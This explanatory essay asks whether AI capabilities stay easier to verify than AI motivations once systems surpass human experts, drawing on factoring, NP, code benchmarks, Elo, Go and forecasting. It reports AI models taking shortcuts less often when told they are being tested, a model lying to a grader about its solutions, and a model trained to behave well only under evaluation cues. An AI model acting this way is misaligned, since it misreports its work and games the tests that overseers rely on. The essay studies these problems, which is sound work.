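# Whether AI capabilities remain easier to verify than AI motivations once systems surpass human experts

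## The claim that capabilities are easier to verify than motivations

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. Developers rely on it to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. People in the field commonly assume that a system's capabilities are much easier to determine than its motivations.

Two results from late 2026 show why. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports working with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to factor a 270-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes. Weis prints both 135-digit factors, so anyone with a computer can multiply them and compare the result with the challenge number. Part of the check can even be done by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product ends in 391, as the challenge number does. Nobody has to trust Weis or understand the method to conclude that Weis and Claude together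 can factor a number of this size.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes putting a newer Claude model, Fable 5.2, into a test environment that contained a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). A company that had seen only the 7% figure would know how Fable 5.2 behaves when told it is in a benchmark, but not how it behaves on an ordinary job. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but this difficulty does not depend on the exact figures.

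An AI system can demonstrate that it is able to factor a large number by doing so, but good behavior in a test does not establish its motivations. It is an open question whether this difference will last once AI systems are better at their tasks than the people who test them.

### Capability claims and motivation claims

A capability claim is a claim that a system can, or cannot, do a task if it tries. A motivation claim is about what a system would try to do, including in situations where nobody has tested it. Evaluators build separate tests for the two, usually called capabilities evaluations and alignment evaluations. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining a capability as something the system would usually succeed at if it tried and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. Its example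 is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. For this model, an alarming capability claim and a reassuring motivation claim are both true.

A capability claim is about what a system can do if it tries, so the evaluator may do almost anything to make it try: reword the request, supply tools, show examples, or train the system further on the task. Researchers call this elicitation. A success that took heavy prompting still demonstrates the capability, although a failure proves little if the system resisted the training. The same help invalidates a test of motivation, because an evaluator who trains a system to copy itself onto another server learns nothing about whether it would have done so unprompted.

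Evaluators have to infer capabilities as well as motivations. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluators observe performance on particular test items and infer the capability behind it. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes may be good at mazes, or the mazes may be easy. The size of the largest maze it reliably solves would be more informative. But one good result can settle more about a capability than about a motivation. A correct factorisation has few explanations other than an ability to factor, whereas a system may behave well in a test because it shares its developers' aims, because it recognised the test, or because the test gave it no incentive to behave badly.

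Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two hypotheses about a system's aims predict exactly the same distribution of observable behaviour in the tests, no analysis of the test data can favour one over the other, even if they imply very different behaviour elsewhere. Such pairs can arise when a system detects and acts on any signal that correlates with testing. To show that a real model can work this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the context conveyed the same purpose only implicitly. Because Santos-Grueiro built the model to do this, the result shows that such behaviour is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

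The evidence on ordinary models is messier. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, which is not what one would expect of systems trying to look good. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and a correct description moved its performance in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. (The line that peralice added did name agent behaviour as the thing measured, which may be why it had an effect.)

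Anthropic reported that an inspection of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these figures and objects that readers cannot correct for this awareness because Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour.

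### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound is evidence that a system can do at least a certain amount, and an upper bound is evidence that it can do no more than that. The factors of RSA-896 supply a lower bound. If Claude had failed to factor a longer number, that would have been weak evidence of an upper bound, because it might have succeeded with another prompt or another month of computing. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the general rule that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper bounds.

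Verifying that an AI system has a capability is easy, but verifying that it lacks one has always required a further argument that the evaluators tried hard enough to find it. Safety decisions often depend on showing that a system lacks a capability. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argues in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that the large developers justify releasing their models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk, and that fixed tests are ceasing to provide those bounds.

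METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In early 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours because the model could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks in the set. The result was fairly strong evidence that the model could handle long tasks, but it did not establish the limit of its abilities.

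Upper bounds on a system's capabilities can be hard to establish even if, as is usually thought, its successes are easy to verify. The worry about superhuman systems is that lower bounds may be hard to establish too.

### Who or what recognises a success

Superhuman here means clearly better than the best human experts at a stated task, not at everything. The measure also needs stating, because winning nearly always and playing in a way no human could are different standards, and a system may meet only one of them. A commenter on the post *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts two game-playing systems. DeepMind's announcement of AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, quotes a verdict that its control was excellent but did not exceed what a human could theoretically achieve. The system that played Dota 2 won almost all of its matches in a public demonstration, and the commenter considers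 it fairly superhuman.

Evaluators judge answers in broadly two ways, by ground truth or by expert judgment. Ground truth is a fact that settles whether an answer is right, regardless of anyone's opinion, such as the product of two numbers or whether it rained on the day a forecast named. Expert judgment is a specialist's opinion of an answer, which evaluators use when no quick ground truth exists, for instance to grade a treatment plan. In practice, people mix the two up. For example, the diagnoses attached to a collection of medical scans are expert judgment if radiologists made them by looking at the scans, even though they look like ground truth. A system that sees more in the scans than radiologists do will sometimes disagree with those diagnoses and be right.

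### The erosion argument

The worry could be called the "erosion argument", since it holds that the advantage of capability claims, that they are easier to verify than claims about motivations, wears away as systems improve.

1. To verify that a system can do a task, someone or something must recognise success at the task.
2. For many tasks the only available judge is a human expert, who either marks the answers or wrote the reference answers beforehand.
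3. A superhuman system gives better answers than the expert would, and sometimes different ones.
4. The expert cannot reliably tell such an answer from a merely good one, or from a wrong one, so for those tasks the test stops working.
5. Capability claims about those tasks are then no longer easy to verify, and their old advantage over motivation claims was a feature of subhuman AI.

David Manheim has stated the central worry in plain terms. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, observes that "what we do to evaluate systems is usually anchored to humans". When a system comes close to the top human level, evaluators often lose the ability to tell whether it has gone past. (Manheim keeps the word superhuman for systems far better than the top humans, a slightly stricter use.)

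The test can fail in more than one way. The milder failure is a ceiling effect. If the best humans and the system all get full marks, we cannot tell from their scores which is better, or by how much. Burden notes that two test-takers who both score 99% may differ widely in ability if the test cannot separate high performers. The more serious failure is that a system's score may fall as it improves. Manheim imagines a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. Because the scan is labelled "healthy", the system loses a mark for being right.

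In that example, the ground truth becomes available later. Some of those patients will develop a cancer that doctors can diagnose after a year, though Manheim doubts whether anyone will go back and check. Treatment recommendations are harder to verify. Suppose the system correctly prescribes a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient. The doctors will judge the prescription a mistake and refuse to give the drug, so there will be no outcome to show that the system was right.

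*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the premise that humans are necessarily poor proxies for ground truth on a superhuman model's decisions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eventual "post-comprehension regime", in which present testing methods no longer measure any significant improvement in the leading language models. In that regime, people lack at least one of four abilities: to reliably write questions that are hard enough, to confirm a reference answer, to assess an answer as a whole, or to tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. Marro, Yu and colleagues think the shift to this regime has already begun.

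Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a version of step 4 from a single principle, that a judge's verdict can depend only on distinctions the judge can draw. If two cases look identical to the marker, the marker must treat them identically. A pass therefore places the system at or above the marker's own level, without showing how far above. The marker gets no warning of this limit, since a pass looks the same whether or not the marker is adequate to the task. The theorems concern only discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but far from sufficient. A program that copies its input back draws every distinction and may understand nothing. The theorems support the logic of the argument, but they don't show that any particular expert is too crude a judge for any particular task.

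### Where the argument can fail

The step from 3 to 4 is less secure than it looks. People without expertise can sometimes check an answer they could never have produced, for example by multiplying the proposed factors of RSA-896. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a set of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer program can evaluate any proposed solution. Manheim grants that mathematics can be checked and that chess programs can be ranked by playing one another. The erosion argument is only about "many tasks", so its force depends largely on which tasks those are and whether they include the dangerous ones.

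Experts who cannot judge a whole answer may also be helped to judge enough of it. Marro and colleagues have AI models criticize one another's answers, and ask people to rule only on specific alleged errors, and only when a panel of AI judges disagrees. Many people could decide whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before it, even if nobody could vouch for the whole proof. In tests of eight models on mathematics, the resulting scores were stable and correlated with outside measures of ability. The verdict is weaker than a judgment of the whole answer, however, because the critics may have missed an error. The method also suits fields where someone can point to the error in a wrong answer, and Marro and colleagues accept that some fields are not like that.

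Finally, the conclusion is a comparison, so it could be false even if many capability tests stopped working. Motivation claims may stay harder to verify for another reason that has little to do with the examiner's skill. The difference between the 34% and the 7% in the Fable 5.2 experiment did not depend on special expertise. Even a more skilled examiner could not tell from those two figures what the model would do when nobody was looking. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart expect that the risks of people misusing AI may be easier to evaluate than the risks of systems acting on misaligned aims, which they think may prove intractable.

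Examiners whom a system has surpassed would also have trouble verifying its motives. While running other tests on Fable 5.2, peralice at first took the grader's reports of cheating for false alarms, because the model had said its solutions used different numbers from those in its code. Only a closer look at the code exposed the lie. If examiners can no longer follow the work, they lose that check too, and claims about capabilities and motives both become harder to verify.

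The sections that follow test these three possibilities in turn, beginning with answers that are easier to check than to find.

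## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

The factoring of RSA-896 shows how much easier an answer can be to check than to find.

Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. RSA-250, which is 20 digits shorter, took about 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

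Checking the factors by hand, with the method children learn at school, takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, products of single digits and a lot of adding up. A patient person could do it in a few days, and a computer needs far less than a second. (A separate test, also quick, confirms that the two factors are themselves prime.)

The gap grows with the size of the number. RSA-2048, a challenge number as long as the keys that protect much of the internet, has 617 digits. Checking its factors would take about five times as much multiplication as checking those of RSA-896. But finding them is still out of reach of conventional computers, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

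An examiner who cannot factor large numbers can still test whether an AI system can. The examiner secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them and gives the system the product, so they know the answer without having to factor anything. If the system succeeds, the examiner can pick longer primes next time, so the test has no ceiling effect. For factoring, people can still write hard enough questions and confirm the reference answers, two abilities that Marro and colleagues worried people would lose.

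The factors alone aren't evidence of who found them or how. Eric Lu factored RSA-260 earlier in the same month and, Scientific American reported, gave almost no details of the method beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper. The factorisation was still correct. But anyone who wants to credit an AI system with the ability has to know what the system contributed, and in Weis's case much of the software already existed. An examiner can determine the system's contribution by watching the work or controlling the conditions, which requires no skill at factoring.

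### Certificates and NP problems

The pair of factors is a certificate, something that lets anyone check an answer without knowing how somebody found it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) One such problem is whether a van can visit 50 given towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Finding a good enough route may be very hard, but anyone can add up the distances on a proposed one.

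The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also quick to solve. Eisele notes that it was still open in December 2026, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. The answer hardly matters to an examiner, because a valid route would prove just as much even if routes were easy to find.

A "no" answer can be harder to check. If a system reports that no route under 1,000 kilometres exists, there may be no short proof of this. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have short proofs for both answers. But for the hardest problems in NP, nobody has found a way to give a short proof of every "no", and most experts believe there isn't one. Proving that something is absent can therefore be hard even in mathematics, much as it is hard to prove that a system lacks a capability.

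An examiner who can ask questions can verify more than one who only reads an answer. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) describes interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a prover who has more computing power or more information. In a standard example, an examiner who cannot tell red from green tests a second person's claim that two balls differ in colour. The examiner hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. Somebody who saw no difference would get this right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Mahran's principle, that a judge's verdict can depend only on distinctions the judge can draw, still holds, because the examiner knows from the coin toss whether the balls were swapped, even without being able to tell them apart.

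In general, a verifier of this kind can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes NP and is probably much larger. However, this theorem applies only to questions with an exact mathematical statement, and nobody has one for "is this a good treatment plan?"

### Wei's five conditions

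In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) extends the idea beyond mathematics. Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve, such as sudoku and crosswords. Some tasks have no such asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

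A layperson can see that photographs load on a website like Instagram, but not whether the site would leak passwords or fail under a hundred million users. This weakens one of Wei's examples, that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works.

Wei's main claim, "verifier's law", is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verifiability here has five parts:

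1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Factoring meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because a number that almost divides RSA-896 is useless. Wei's example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests many solutions, has worked on similar problems. If a system finds a smaller hexagon than anyone has published, measuring it is enough to show that the system has beaten every recorded human attempt at that problem, but not that a smaller hexagon is impossible.

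Wei wrote these conditions with training in mind, and an examiner doesn't need all of them. Training may need millions of verdicts, so a check that takes a year is useless for training. An examiner who only wants to know whether a system can design a working drug could wait a year for one verdict. The examiner still needs an objective truth and a check that tracks it.

If verifier's law is right, AI systems should surpass experts first at tasks that are easy to check, and the erosion argument would begin to apply later than one might fear. Wei's evidence is that most past benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei says, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular. We would therefore mostly see progress on tasks that are easy to check, whether or not AI was also improving at the others.

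### Is verification easier in general?

The complexity class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, such as solving a sudoku or finding a password. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people draw far too broad a lesson from such problems when they conclude that verification is generally easier than generation. He argues that the examples support only the narrower claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy.

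Wentworth's counterexample is halting, a property that is easy to give a program but impossible to check in general. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one that halts is trivial, since it can print a single word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the person who sets the task can refuse a doubtful answer. If I ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one that is 6.0000001 inches, I would need very precise instruments to check it, but I could instead ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if I ask for a program that halts, I might get one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. I don't have to work out whether the axioms are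 consistent, because I can send the program back and ask for one that obviously halts.

Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for an answer that seems obviously fine, so the examiner will not know to send it back. Wentworth also doubted everyday examples such as peer review, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If the penalty for missing an error were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a bad answer is enough to make delegating work to AI useful.

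Christiano's better reply, I think most readers will find, is about software security.

Telling whether a large program has a security flaw is very hard, but confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody has correctly said where it is. If others dispute the flaw, that person can demonstrate it by attacking the program. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work while people check only the flaws it reports. Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice when they had failed to recognise a real flaw, so a lack of known examples proves little. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm once somebody has pointed them out, and had found none among the entries to a contest for deceptive code. Another commenter noted that fixing one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

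Whether a capability claim is easier to check than an answer is to find depends on what the examiner wants to establish. An examiner who wants a lower bound on a system's capability needs only one success they can check, and can reject anything unclear. An examiner who wants to know that a piece of work has no hidden defect faces the problem Wentworth describes. Rejecting unclear answers also limits what the exam measures. If the examiner rejects every program that does not obviously halt, the exam measures skill at writing programs that obviously halt, and a system whose best work is harder to follow gets no credit for it.

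### Four groups of tasks

Tasks fall into four groups according to what settles whether an answer is good.

| What settles it | Examples | What the examiner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate | Factoring, formal mathematics, code with complete tests | Run the check |
| Later events | Forecasts, drug trials | Record the answer and wait |
| A human response | Persuasion | Measure what people believe or do afterwards |
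| Expert opinion only | Strategy, philosophy, research taste (a sense of which questions are worth studying) | Find experts and trust them |

The erosion argument applies most directly to tasks where expert opinion is the only way to judge an answer. Tests for other tasks can still work after a system surpasses the experts, but they have other weaknesses. A drug trial, for example, may still be running when the system that designed the drug is no longer in use.

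A task can change groups when someone builds a checker. Wei calls this front-loading the work, and gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, which takes skill to mark until somebody writes an answer key. Similarly, a hospital that follows its patients for a year can check diagnoses from scans against later events instead of relying on expert opinion. Software repair has moved further than either, and its history shows how a checker can fail.

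### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Programmers traditionally judged a bug fix by reading it, but SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses tests instead. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software, and a system solves one if its change to the code passes tests that the system has not seen.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked systems. They used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. They also had it write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch any that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the original patches (19.78%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

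One of the problems involved sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only one password, "secret". 25 of the system's patches did not convert other kinds of password, such as numbers, into text, but all 25 passed. The tests were no better on SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, where Yu and colleagues strengthened them for a similar share of problems.

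The count of 2,184 wrong patches is approximate, because tests can also fail correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but the final count still depends on the revised tests being fair.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests that require something the problem description does not mention. Where AI judges flagged such a requirement, 90% of the failing patches failed only the tests of the requested change and broke nothing else. Where neither judge flagged one, 51% did. We would expect this difference if some of the failing patches were correct, although other differences between the problems could also contribute. An overly strict test penalises a system for finding a good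 solution that the developers had not thought of, much as the "healthy" label penalised Manheim's cancer-detecting system.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) replaces tests with machine-checked proofs for the same 500 problems. A proof covers every input that the specification (an exact statement of what the code should do) allows, while a test tries only a few. In one problem, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires that every point lie inside the frame and that each side of the frame touch a point. Someone who could not have fixed the program can understand that requirement and let the proof checker confirm that the code meets it.

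Ma and colleagues first measured how much the ordinary tests had missed. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems according to those tests. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix, and the share that survived was 58.2%. This is the division of labour that Christiano proposed, since finding such an input may take ingenuity but anyone can run it. (The audit does assume that the reference fix is right wherever the two differ.)

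When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, it solved about 95% of the problems. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI systems. Those that failed usually left out some of the required behaviour. A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people wanted. Somebody still has to judge that, although a short specification is usually easier to judge than the code.

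Some software work cannot be checked this way at all. When Ma and colleagues tried the method on 266 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, it failed on 24. In 22 of these, the reference patch changed nothing that a specification could capture, and most of those patches only renamed or moved code. Experts still have to judge whether the program is better organised afterwards.

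## Contests, forecasts and decisions judged by their results

Experts once judged chess programs by their moves. Manheim imagines someone trying to measure their progress in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs in about the right order. By the late 1990s this method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. Playing against the programs would not have helped much either, because a grandmaster who keeps losing cannot necessarily tell a slightly stronger opponent from a vastly stronger one.

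Evaluators compare chess programs, known as engines, by having them play one another. The rules determine the winner, so nobody needs to understand the moves. According to Manheim, this is how we know that engines did not become much better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system turns the results of games into ratings. A player's rating rises after better results than it predicted and falls after worse ones. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has Rb, A's expected score per game is

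E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. (This is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which evaluators also use to rank chatbots by people's votes.) If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 0.99.

Leads this large are hard to measure directly because scores approach 100%, a ceiling effect. A player who leads by 1,000 points would score 99.7%, and distinguishing that from 99% would take many games. Testing engines against opponents of similar strength avoids the problem. If engine A leads engine B by 400 points and B leads the human world champion by 400, the formula predicts that A would score 99% against the champion, even if the two never play.

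These measurements can be very precise. Between closely matched engines, a lead of five rating points raises the expected score by only 0.7 percentage points. Measuring the lead to within five points therefore takes up to about 18,500 games at 95% confidence, with fewer needed if many are draws. Engines can play that many games, which would be impractical for two grandmasters. However, the ratings only compare players with one another, so they do not show how far the best engine is from perfect play.

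### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Predicting the result of an unplayed game also assumes that a player who beats the stronger of two opponents would beat the weaker one too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception in the board game Go.

Researchers attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, by training a second program only to beat it, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. From those games alone, the Elo formula would place the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, but human amateurs beat the attacker.

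The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Letting it calculate for longer helps only somewhat, as it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

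One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of these games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a newer version, but after further training the attacker won 47% of 400. *Beyond the Board* describes another attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games, or 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, training against a series of new attackers, and replacing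 KataGo's type of neural network with another. Some stopped the known attacks, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that defeated all three, in one case with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. The trick also works on at least five other superhuman Go programs, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

KataGo's rating is still a good guide to how it does against ordinary opponents, but it is evidence of average strength and does not rule out a blind spot that an opponent could exploit every time. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the blind spot they found. They concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, although they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

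The episode is partly encouraging for examiners. People who could not have beaten KataGo by playing well used an automated search to find its weakness, then confirmed it using the rules of Go.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be judged without an opponent, by comparing them with what happened. Most forecasts are probabilities, which a single outcome rarely proves wrong, so evaluators average over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean of (o − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

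Suppose Ann gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the 90% event happens. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.18. Ben, who is more cautious, says 60%, 50% and 40%. His squared errors are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, for a mean of 0.19. Ann's score is slightly better, but three questions are far too few to show that she is the better forecaster.

A forecaster cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If they believe an event has probability q but report p, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100% to sound decisive.

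Scoring forecasts requires no skill at forecasting, so forecasting tests should keep working after AI systems surpass every human. Because some events are hard for anyone to predict and nobody knows the best achievable score, evaluators compare forecasters with one another, as in chess, ideally on the same questions.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, are the usual human standard. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists earlier Brier scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares superforecasters with AI systems. The superforecasters scored 0.096, and the best language model scored 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 when it could not.

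By July 2026 that lead had nearly vanished, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which no AI model had done before. The institute cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024.

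Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and barely updated their forecasts. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price on many questions, so a model can score well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

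Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due, and none demonstrably did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The forecasters had seen a price ten days older, so copying it would have scored slightly worse than the due-date price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

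As with the factoring of RSA-896, a good result is evidence of the system's own ability only if the examiner knows what help the system had.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It reports that in September 2025 the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the AI system was at one point below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a 90% forecast then has a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a 100% forecast, so one such success is weak evidence that the superforecasters are better.

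The fairest current test is probably the one run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. The latest deficit corresponds to about 0.3%.

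Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine of ten in the spring tournament (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). That tournament had 99 shared questions, and the margin of error on the difference between the teams was about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now considers them close. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.) In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

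In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. At fair odds, the chance of doing that by luck is at most about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. The result would be impressive for a trader chosen in advance, but less so for one noticed because of the profit, since thousands of others may have tried and lost.

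On this evidence, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best humans, but not clearly better. The evidence mostly covers near-term forecasts, because forecasts can't be scored until the events happen. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons. An AI system that was superhuman at forecasting ten years ahead would probably be obsolete before anyone could confirm its ability.

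### Strategic advice

Advice is harder to judge by its results than a forecast is. An election takes place whatever a forecaster says, but advice has a result only if somebody follows it, and then nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. For example, Fluri and colleagues note that if a court jails a suspect, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would have reoffended.

Judging a system by its results works best when there are many similar cases. Manheim counts AI-driven cars as superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers, and every journey adds to the evidence. Even this evidence doesn't show whether the cars could also be safer than people at much higher speeds, because they must obey the speed limit.

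A company's decision about whether to enter a new market is much harder to judge by its result than a chess move. Two chess engines can play thousands of games from the same position, but the company cannot go back and try the alternative. The result may also take years, and a recession may ruin a good plan.

Suppose that half of a typical strategist's decisions turn out well, and that 55% of an AI adviser's do. Over 780 independent decisions, the strategist would average 390 successes and the adviser 429. Chance alone would move the strategist's total by more than 27 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so 418 successes would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The adviser would reach 418 about 80% of the time, the usual standard for a test's power to detect a real difference. With fewer decisions, the test would miss the adviser's advantage more often.

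At one major decision a month, 780 decisions would take 65 years. A larger advantage would show up much sooner:

| Adviser's true success rate | Decisions needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

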